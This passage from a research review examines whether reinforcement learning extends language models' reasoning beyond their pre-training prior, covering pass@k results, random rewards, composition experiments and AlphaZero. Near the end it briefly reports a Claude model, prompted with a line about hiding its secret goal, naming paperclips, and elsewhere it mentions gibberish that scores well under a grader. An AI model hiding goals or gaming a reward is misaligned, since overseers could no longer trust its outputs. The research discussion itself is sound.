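RL gave this model no solutions to these problems that it couldn't already find. But the original model solved them nearly a quarter of the time, so even a small RL run would have had many successes to reinforce. We can infer little from this result about problems that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

Du and colleagues also studied how RL changed the internal activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features that people can often interpret. The features that grew most during RL concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when the grader required the correct answer in the correct format, but changed much less when the grader ignored format. Adding the same features by hand to the original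 model, without RL, raised its score under the strict grader to 19.2%. Much of the early gain therefore came from putting answers in a format the grader could read.

Training for another 2,000 steps did more, raising the score that ignores the wrapper from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The test with 64 samples used the other model, so it is unknown whether the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already solve the problems behind this gain.

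### How the prior steers training

Researchers seldom know what is in a model's pre-training data, so it is hard to trace a habit back to pre-training. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training their own models, with 150 million and one billion weights. The data included three sets of solved mathematics problems, each in a recognisable style. The solutions in TinyGSM were short programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 were programs in a different format, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 were in ordinary language.

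After pre-training on all three, the small model mixed the styles. RL on GSM8K made it write almost only in the TinyGSM style within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose fastest during that switch. By the end, pass@64 had fallen slightly, as it had in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

The style that came to dominate during RL was usually the one in which the model was most accurate, even if it was not the most common at the start. In one mixture, 62% of the model's answers began in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, yet TinyGSM came to dominate. This makes sense if the outcome depends on how often each style earns a reward, which reflects both its frequency and its accuracy. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the less accurate style dominated and the final score was lower. The model's initial mix of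 styles had barely changed, so sampling the model before RL would not have predicted the different outcome.

The format a model settled on also depended on its size. With the same training data, the small model came to answer in TinyGSM's code format and the billion-weight model in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was large enough to answer correctly in ordinary language, while the small model needed the simpler code.

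RL did more than select a style. A model pre-trained only on TinyGSM still improved, and models trained with RL on GSM8K also got better at harder problems they had not seen during RL. So *Echo Chamber* supports the view that pre-training directs what RL amplifies, but its results don't imply that RL only rearranges answers the model could already give.

Pre-training can also give a model general habits or leave it without them. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same RL to two base models of about three billion weights, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen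 solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen often checked its work and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either. To test whether this caused the gap between the two models, they fine-tuned Llama before RL on solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed such habits. After RL, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with these habits but wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, while filler text of the same length didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from correct answers or extra length.

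They got a similar result by continuing Llama's pre-training on web pages about mathematics that contained these habits. Another model rewrote the pages as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on this material, but not after training on similarly rewritten pages that lacked the habits. Each set held only 8.3 million tokens, while many models are pre-trained on trillions.

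This is good evidence that the prior matters, because Gandhi and colleagues changed the prior and kept the RL the same. It also counts against treating the prior as a fixed limit, since Llama exceeded its apparent ceiling of 30% after a small amount of extra training that contained no correct answers to the puzzles.

### Gains from random rewards

If RL mostly amplifies what the prior already favours, it might help even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025 problems, which are newer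 than the model.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a rule in the GRPO algorithm that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. Suppose clipping removes the incentive to change a probability further once it has risen or fallen by a fifth. For a token at 1%, the limits are 0.8% and 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the lower limit is 72%, but the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes on likely tokens and none of the upward ones. Behaviours that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such behaviour was working through a problem in code, which often led to the right answer.

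*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers contamination, the presence of test problems in the pre-training data, as an explanation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a set of uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too small to explain the gains from random rewards and attributes them to the model's strength. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few of them. The paper reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and states that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's.

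Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics when they trained it with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. When they used 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, it hardly improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. They then gave random rewards to a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model, which lacked Qwen's strong bias towards mathematics. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions stayed almost intact. After training on 10,000 mixed prompts, all three collapsed.

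Their explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever habit a model already has there, which helps or hurts depending on whether the habit is good or bad. However, the two sets differed in size as well as subject, and the model saw each of the 100 prompts many more times, so repetition may explain the effect as much as narrowness does. OLMo 3's 86% score before training also suggests that it already had good habits on school problems, so bad habits alone do not easily explain its collapse.

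Mao and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its samples. They took one version of OLMo-2 from the end of pre-training and another from shortly after mid-training began. They recorded answers from each version, assigned random rewards to them, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards.

| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best of 16 runs |
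|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from both sets of answers. Both versions learned from the same samples, so the quality of a model's samples can't be the whole explanation. Memorised test questions are also an unlikely cause, because the problems were newly generated. However, the average gains are much smaller than the best ones, so a random-reward run usually achieves little.

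Much of Qwen's improvement on a familiar benchmark required no information about which answers were right, so such an improvement is poor evidence that RL taught new reasoning. The size of an improvement also depends on the starting score, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that RL should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training.

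### Problems the starting model never solved

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reported the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights for an unusually long time on a wide range of tasks. On some tasks, the starting model never produced a correct solution, however often they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. The contrast was clearest on unfamiliar kinds of task.

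RL may only amplify abilities the starting model already has, even when that model fails every attempt in a test. Repeated failure never proves a success rate of zero, and a long RL run draws far more samples than a test does, so the first successes may have been rare accidents that training then made common. But if RL can raise a success rate from too low to measure to nearly 100%, the starting model's measured abilities are a poor practical guide to what RL can produce.

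Two features of *ProRL* affect how widely its result applies. Its starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a plain base model. The researchers also periodically reset the reference model from which the KL penalty measures distance. As the calculation with repeated rounds showed, such resets remove any fixed limit on how far the model can move in total.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), by Bansal and colleagues, starts from much weaker models. They pre-trained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and saved versions along the way. RL on the version saved after only 4 billion tokens raised its GSM8K score on one attempt from about 2% to about 18%. For versions saved from about 10 billion tokens on, RL alone scored higher on one attempt than SFT on written solutions, and matched SFT followed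 by RL.

The effect of RL at larger k depended on whether SFT came first. When they applied RL directly to a saved version of the model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they applied SFT first, pass@32 rose during SFT and then fell slightly during RL, while pass@1 kept rising. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left little for it to discover during RL.

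This can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models were trained with RL after pre-training, without SFT in between. But Qwen's pre-training data include synthetic mathematics that its developers haven't published. If that material resembles worked solutions, pre-training may already have had the same effect as SFT.

The early gains have limits. On MATH, a harder benchmark, RL improved the saved versions by 5 to 10 points but never matched SFT. Before 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a lot and others not at all, so the researchers reported the best of four. They also tested k only up to 32, and the crossings that Yue and colleagues saw often came at higher values.

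### Adding a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to use the hardest problems, from which a model learns nothing under GRPO because every attempt fails. They first sampled a model 256 times on each training problem to find which ones it solved rarely or never. They then chose 20 problems near the limit of its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

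They applied the method to five models with seven or eight billion weights and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. On average, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts each. They also failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

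The average for ordinary RL combines opposite results. Ordinary RL raised pass@256 on all three tests for Qwen3-8B, by about 14 points on average, but lowered it on all three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by about 15. Qwen3-8B did better with ordinary RL than with the teacher's help on two of the three tests. Even within one study, then, ordinary RL can widen or narrow the set of problems a model can solve.

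It is unclear whether the 9.8 points came from the teacher or from RL, because the main comparison has no version that learned from the teacher without RL. The sixty or so teacher solutions may have mattered despite their small number, since the teacher's instructions asked for self-reflection and for exploring several approaches. These are close to the habits that greatly improved Llama in the work of Gandhi and colleagues. The teacher may have supplied the habits, and RL may have taught the model to use them well. Testing the teacher's solutions and RL separately would show whether either is enough.

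Some of the "unsolved" problems may also have gone unsolved because of how the models were tested. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 46.7%. Such a low score for a model built to reason suggests a problem with the test set-up. If its long solutions were cut off before reaching an answer, for instance, learning to finish sooner would be counted as an extension of its reasoning.

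### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in their starting models and in how many attempts they allow, and both affect the result.

| Experiment | Starting model | Attempts (k) | Change in pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama base models | Up to 1,024 | Falls below the starting model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Small model trained from scratch | 64 | Falls slightly |
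| *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, SFT first | Early version of a small model | 32 | Falls slightly during RL |
| *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, RL only | Early version of a small model | 32 | Rises |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary RL | Five models of 7–8 billion weights | 256 | Down 0.5 points on average |
| Cai and colleagues, with a teacher | Five models of 7–8 billion weights | 256 | Up 9.8 points on average |

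The answer depends partly on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. At a k of 1, almost any successful RL looks like progress. At a very large k, the starting model gets credit for solutions so rare that hardly anyone would see them. A solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is useful to someone with an automatic checker, but anyone else would have no way to tell which of the 256 answers is right.

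The choice of task affects the result because some tests leave little room for improvement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already solved 95.4% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so RL could add at most 4.6 points there but could lose many more. *ProRL* found its clearest gains on tasks where the starting model scored zero, so its score could only rise. Both kinds of test are valid, but tests on familiar competition problems tend to favour the view that RL only amplifies what a model can already do, while tests on unfamiliar puzzles tend to favour the view that it adds new abilities.

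Longer training helps explain the gains in *ProRL* and in the work of Du and colleagues, but it can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 kept falling as training went on in the run that Yue and colleagues tracked. A long run on a fixed set of problems may keep narrowing the model's answers, whereas varied tasks keep giving it new solutions to find. The KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this narrowing. When Yue and colleagues added a very weak one, pass@128 dropped further, but Zhao and colleagues kept pass@64 steady with a stronger one.

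The reward matters too. Almost all these studies reward only a correct final answer, whereas Clay and colleagues found that partial credit made rare behaviours easier to train.

The two sides may also disagree more about wording than substance. Suppose a task takes five steps, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It completes the task about once in 100,000 attempts, so it would score zero on almost any practical test. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time. The trained model can then do a task that the base model almost never could, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. Experiments on composition test whether models learn to combine skills in this way.

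## How models acquire skills the base model lacks

A model can have every part of a skill and still never perform the whole skill. Suppose a model gets each of three steps right 90% of the time when doing them separately. If combining the steps added no difficulty, it would complete all three about 73% of the time. A model that almost never completes them must be failing at something else, such as noticing that there is a second step or using the result of one step in the next. Researchers call the ability to combine steps composition. It matters for the argument about the prior because a base model may lack a composed skill even though pre-training supplied all its parts.

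### Teaching f and g and withholding f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can supply the missing composition. They wrote 25 small functions that alter a string of characters and gave them meaningless names, so that a model couldn't guess from the name what a function did. One, func_16, removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aab" into "ab". Another, func_15, puts brackets around every letter, so applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»".

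The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the single functions. The model worked out examples with each definition in view, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on its own correct answers (rejection fine-tuning) with the definitions removed. After that, it had to work from memory. They then ran RL on copies of this model, rewarding only the correct final string. One copy practised single functions and another practised problems that nested two functions. They tested both copies on nested functions that neither had combined during RL.

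The copy trained on single functions reached about 90% on them, but stayed below 25% on two-function problems and near zero on three-function problems. The copy trained on two-function problems reached 64% on new ones. It also improved on longer chains absent from its training, from about 5% to 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four.

Yuan and colleagues had another model sort the answers to three-function problems by type of mistake. Before practice on composition, more than half the answers ignored the nesting, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining failures were errors in carrying out a single function.

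The training method mattered as well as the problems. When the researchers used rejection fine-tuning instead of RL on the same two-function problems, the model scored only 15% on new ones and never above 2.6% on problems with three functions. Both methods train the model on its own successes, but RL also makes failed answers less likely, which may partly explain the difference.

Learning to compose string functions even helped with a different task. Yuan and colleagues taught a model both the string functions and the basic arithmetic of Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used. The model solved about 17% of three-number puzzles before RL on composed string problems and 35% afterwards, with no further Countdown practice. A model that had the same RL but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

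These results look quite different from those of Yue and colleagues, whose base models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, which fits Yue and colleagues' findings. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL seems only to amplify existing skills when researchers test it on problems the base model can already solve.

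The starting model, however, could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts. Although the researchers had withheld examples of composition, the model still composed functions occasionally, so RL had successes to reinforce. The evidence for a new skill therefore comes from the longer chains. Rewarding two-function solutions made three-, four- and five-function solutions much more common, which one would not have predicted from how many of those problems the starting model could solve given many attempts.

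### Experiments where the parts did not combine

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL can fail to combine skills a model already has. The experiment used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements if supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues started RL on two-part problems, which their model sometimes solved, while this experiment started on three-part problems.

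In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised a model's score on each skill above 69%, but the gains rarely carried over to problems that needed two skills together. This resembles the result for the copy of Llama trained only on single functions. The reward did not depend on combining skills in either case. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for composed tasks.

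A model can learn from a few examples of composition what it does not learn from RL alone. On string problems with four functions, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that RL alone stayed below 3%. Supervised training on compositions brought the model to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget. Most of the gain came from the supervised stage, so the experiment is better evidence of what RL requires beforehand than of what it adds.

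The best evidence that RL can teach a model new skills comes from experiments in which researchers know everything the model saw before RL. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used RL to reward it only for correct final answers. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved, even with far more samples. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved quickly and then levelled off, much as it had for Yuan and colleagues.

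Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree. The tree for (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, while the tree for a − (b − (c − d)) is right-heavy because most of its operations are in the right-hand branch. During RL, models mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on right-heavy ones. A model can therefore learn to combine skills in general and still fail on particular structures.

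### Measuring the parts and the whole separately

Qu argues that these results conflict because the models started from different states, and proposes measuring two things before RL begins. The first is coverage of complete solutions, which the tester estimates as pass@k at the largest k that compute allows. The second is how reliably the model carries out each component step. The tester supplies the current state of the problem and names the operation to perform, so the model doesn't have to decide what comes next. The score is that of the least reliable step, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong.

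| Case | Complete solutions | Component steps | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Common enough to sample | Reliable | Ordinary RL |
| Missing composition | Too rare to sample | Reliable | Examples of composition, easier problems first, or partial credit |
| Missing components | Too rare to sample | Unreliable | Teaching the steps by SFT or mid-training |

In a fourth case, the model solves the problems but fails on the steps, which suggests a fault in the test. The model may be using a different method or may have memorised the answers. Which case a model falls into also depends on the sampling budget.

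Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, with 9 wrapping round to 0. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Every test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models on F alone or on F and G separately, then gave some of them 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. Each version made 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems, then went through the same RL and was tested again. The reward required the answer and every intermediate step to be right.

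The table gives the success rate on a single attempt before and after RL, averaged over three RL runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 mixed sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
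| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The fourth row is the most important. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly, but none solved any mixed problems before RL. RL then did not improve the two Qwen models. When Qwen3-1.7B was first given 100 examples of mixed sequences, RL raised its score from 6.4% to 45.2%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%, so RL had enabled it to solve new problems as well as to solve more often the ones it already could.

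Gemma's jump from 0% to 47.6% is probably not a counterexample, because the model had rare successes for RL to amplify. Qu checked Gemma's training logs and found that before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those exactly once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. A model with that rate would have a 64% chance of failing all 9,600 attempts in the test, so Gemma's initial 0% was not strong evidence that it couldn't compose. The explanation is convincing, but Qu arrived at it after seeing the result. A better test would count successes on the training problems first and use them to predict which models will improve.

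### Whether measuring the parts adds anything

The third row of the table doesn't fit the scheme well. Models that had learned F alone and then 300 mixed sequences still failed almost completely when asked to perform G by itself. By Qu's measurements they were missing a component, so RL shouldn't have helped, but it improved them considerably. They used G correctly inside some full solutions, so they seem to have learned it only as part of a sequence.

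Qu admits that the experiment doesn't yet establish that component reliability predicts anything that coverage doesn't. In the table, the rule that RL helps if the model has solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts is right in 17 of the 18 cases, all but Gemma with F and G. A rule based on whether the model can perform both operations separately is right in only 13.

Examples of the whole task were more useful to models that had already learned its parts. After training on 100 mixed sequences, every model that had learned both operations had some coverage, while no model that had learned only F had any. So how reliably a model performs each operation may be a better predictor of how much supervised training it needs than of what RL will do afterwards.

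Qu also proposes a test that gives the model the first steps of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes. If a model never solves a four-step problem by itself but often finishes after seeing two steps, it can probably carry out the later steps and has trouble getting started or choosing an approach. Varying the help can show more. If naming the next operation helps a great deal, the model had trouble choosing it, whereas a model that needs only the current state of the problem had trouble keeping track.

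Qu gives no results for this test, which would also need a baseline. A model that gets each of four steps right half the time, and has no special difficulty combining them, solves the whole problem about 6% of the time. If it is given the first two steps, it finishes 25% of the time, and if it is given three, 50%, because fewer steps remain. Supplying steps reveals a problem with composition only if it raises the success rate by more than this.

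### How far past its pre-training a model can go

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied how far RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those it gained in pre-training, using arithmetic word problems whose length they could control. They pre-trained a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the pre-trained model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. An answer counted only if the reasoning was also correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

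RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of the length the model had seen in pre-training. On longer problems, it also raised pass@128, by up to 42%, provided that the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Pass@128 rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had practised on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's ability when the practice problems are hard for it but not out of reach. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and choosing again as it improves, because problems that were once too hard become suitable.

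Another experiment varied the kind of story in which the problems were set. Pre-training included long problems with one kind of story, but a second kind appeared only in two-operation problems. RL then included both kinds at every length up to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, RL failed on it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest problems of that kind. Its correct solutions to short problems mostly copied patterns from the familiar stories, but more of its correct solutions to long problems had different structures.

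This is good evidence that pre-training can supply very simple components which RL then combines. But 1% of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens of two-step problems, and the experiment doesn't show whether the proportion or the absolute amount matters. If the proportion matters, few specialised subjects would reach 1% of a web-scale training set.

### Dividing a budget between stages

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to divide a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, keeping pre-training the same. One RL practice problem, which the model attempts six times, uses as much compute as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of that length, the best single-attempt results came from using 80% of the compute for mid-training and 20% for RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of the compute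 for RL worked better, although some mid-training still helped. In this experiment, showing the model solutions during mid-training was the more compute-efficient way to make it reliable on problems of the length it trained on, while RL did more to help it solve longer ones.

To learn how pre-training affects RL, researchers have to vary the pre-training, which is very expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it in chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained models with 5 million to one billion weights to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Next they fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, which is a form of reasoning in chess moves instead of words. Finally they ran RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct.

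Their results fit a simple formula:

score after RL = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here L is the model's prediction loss on human games after pre-training, C is the computation spent on RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term means that models that predict human games better score higher after a given amount of RL. The second means that each tenfold increase in RL computation adds the same number of points, g, which is larger for models that have seen more games. The rank correlation between the loss and the score after RL strengthened from 0.93 with little RL to 0.99 with a great deal.

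So longer RL did not remove the effect of pre-training, at least over the range the researchers studied. The formula can't hold forever, since no score can exceed 100%. They had enough data to estimate where scores would level off for their 20-million-weight model, and that ceiling also depended on the pre-training loss. They found a similar pattern in mathematics, using versions of a one-billion-weight model pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

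The strength of this correlation is a little surprising, because Chen and colleagues found that prediction loss can be a poor guide to coverage. Chess is probably an unusually favourable case. Almost everything in a record of a chess game is relevant to playing chess, whereas the loss on web text averages over many subjects unrelated to the task.

When the budget was small, nearly all of it was best spent on pre-training. RL's best share grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-weight model. These results are for success on one attempt. With 16 attempts, RL added little to the larger models, and more pre-training was often a better use of the budget.

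Shen and colleagues also tracked individual moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. A model plays a move with a 4% probability about once in 25 attempts, but it solves a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 16,000.

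### What AlphaZero shows

The best-known argument against the importance of the prior comes from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved through RL. Its successor AlphaZero started from random play, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo. If a system can become the best player in the world without human examples, human data can't set a general limit on what RL can achieve and might even hold it back.

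AlphaZero also differed from AlphaGo in its network design, so *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari et al., 2025) ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 Go board. One agent learned by RL from scratch. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players, then trained with RL under a KL penalty that kept their play close to what they had learned by imitation. The agent trained from scratch beat the others in 66% of games when the penalty was weak and in 92% when the penalty was five times stronger.

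This is evidence that a prior can limit a system's performance, but much of the effect may come from the penalty rather than from imitation. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same optimal play. But they argue that developers can't simply remove the penalty for language models, because the models may then start producing gibberish that scores well.

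A second experiment was meant to show the same effect in a language model. The task was to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one. RL raised a small Qwen model's score on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the model was first fine-tuned on answers without working, it scored only 80% after the same RL. It had learned to answer at once, so it no longer wrote out the reasoning that RL could have improved. Earlier training can therefore make RL less effective, but the experiment tested only one narrow kind of fine-tuning and is weak evidence about pre-training on varied text.

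AlphaZero's success is harder to repeat in language because rewards are rarer. When a program plays against itself, one side wins almost every game, so even random play produces plenty of rewards. Its opponent improves along with it, so the difficulty rises with its skill. A network that writes random text would practically never produce a correct solution to a mathematics problem, and its reward would stay at zero. A language model also chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, while Go on a 9×9 board offers at most 82 choices per turn. Han and colleagues call RL from scratch in natural language infeasible and suggest starting with artificial tasks that use far fewer symbols.

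AlphaZero shows that high ability doesn't require imitating humans. It doesn't refute the claim about coverage, because self-play solves the problem of rare rewards in a way that few other tasks allow. For now, language models need pre-training to succeed often enough for RL to improve them.

### Combining what different authors knew

Another argument is that models need a text prior but aren't limited by it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text. A base model learns internal features that help it predict many authors at once, such as one that signals a weak king in chess or a gap in a proof, rather than storing each author separately. Most chess games on the web are by mediocre players, so a base model will usually play like one. But if the data also include games by world champions, predicting those games well requires features that reflect what a champion notices. Post-training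 can then teach the model to use these features in every game and combine them with features learned from authors who knew nothing about chess.

On this view, the average author determines how a base model behaves by default but has much less effect on what post-training can turn it into. The transfer from string problems to Countdown fits this view well, because the habit of composition that the model strengthened on string problems made its knowledge of Countdown more useful.

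Qu's experiment shows where the argument can fail. Two of the three models performed both operations perfectly and still gained nothing from RL. A model may have the right features without ever using them together, and a reward for complete solutions can't reinforce a combination the model never produces. Similarly, a model trained on the work of biologists and statisticians may have the knowledge needed for a discovery that neither group could make, yet produce it too rarely for anyone to see. How often this happens is an empirical question, and it probably depends on how many separate pieces the model must combine at once.

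### New mathematics as evidence

In 2026, AI systems began to produce new mathematical results. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). By July, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

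Neither result can have been in the training text, since no human had found it before. They show that a language model's outputs are not confined to what the people who wrote its training text knew. They also make it hard to maintain that RL and prompting only retrieve solutions stored during pre-training.

These results don't show how much post-training contributed, because nobody has published a comparison with the base models. A base model might occasionally write the same proof, or it might never do so in any practical number of attempts. Post-training could greatly increase the number of finished proofs by making each step more reliable, or by introducing steps that the base model would practically never have taken.

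Qu's test with supplied steps might distinguish these possibilities, though sampling complete proofs from a base model couldn't. A researcher could give the base model the published proof up to each important choice and measure how often it continues correctly. If it usually does, post-training mainly made its choices more reliable. If it almost never finds certain steps, then post-training, or the search that a developer built around the model, supplied something the base model lacked at those steps. The base model's pre-training would need to have ended before the proof appeared, because a newer model could have been trained on the proof.

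## How the prior shapes a model's character

The prior may affect a model's character as well as its skills. Character here means tendencies, such as honesty, flattery or malice, that show up across many tasks. One explanation is that the model learns in pre-training which traits tend to occur together in people, and post-training then generalises according to those associations.

### Many characters and one assistant

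Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the older idea that a language model simulates characters in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim that a model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training, they argue, then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose replies users read.

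Simulating characters helps a model predict text. For example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. A base model can also serve as a crude assistant without more training if a developer puts sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. On this account, post-training also gets the model to simulate an assistant, but more thoroughly.

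Some odd behaviour in finished assistants fits the account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with a line about hiding its secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips, a common goal for runaway AIs in stories. Post-training probably did not reward any of this. But a model could also produce such lines by copying common phrases, so a better test is whether the account predicts the effects of new training.

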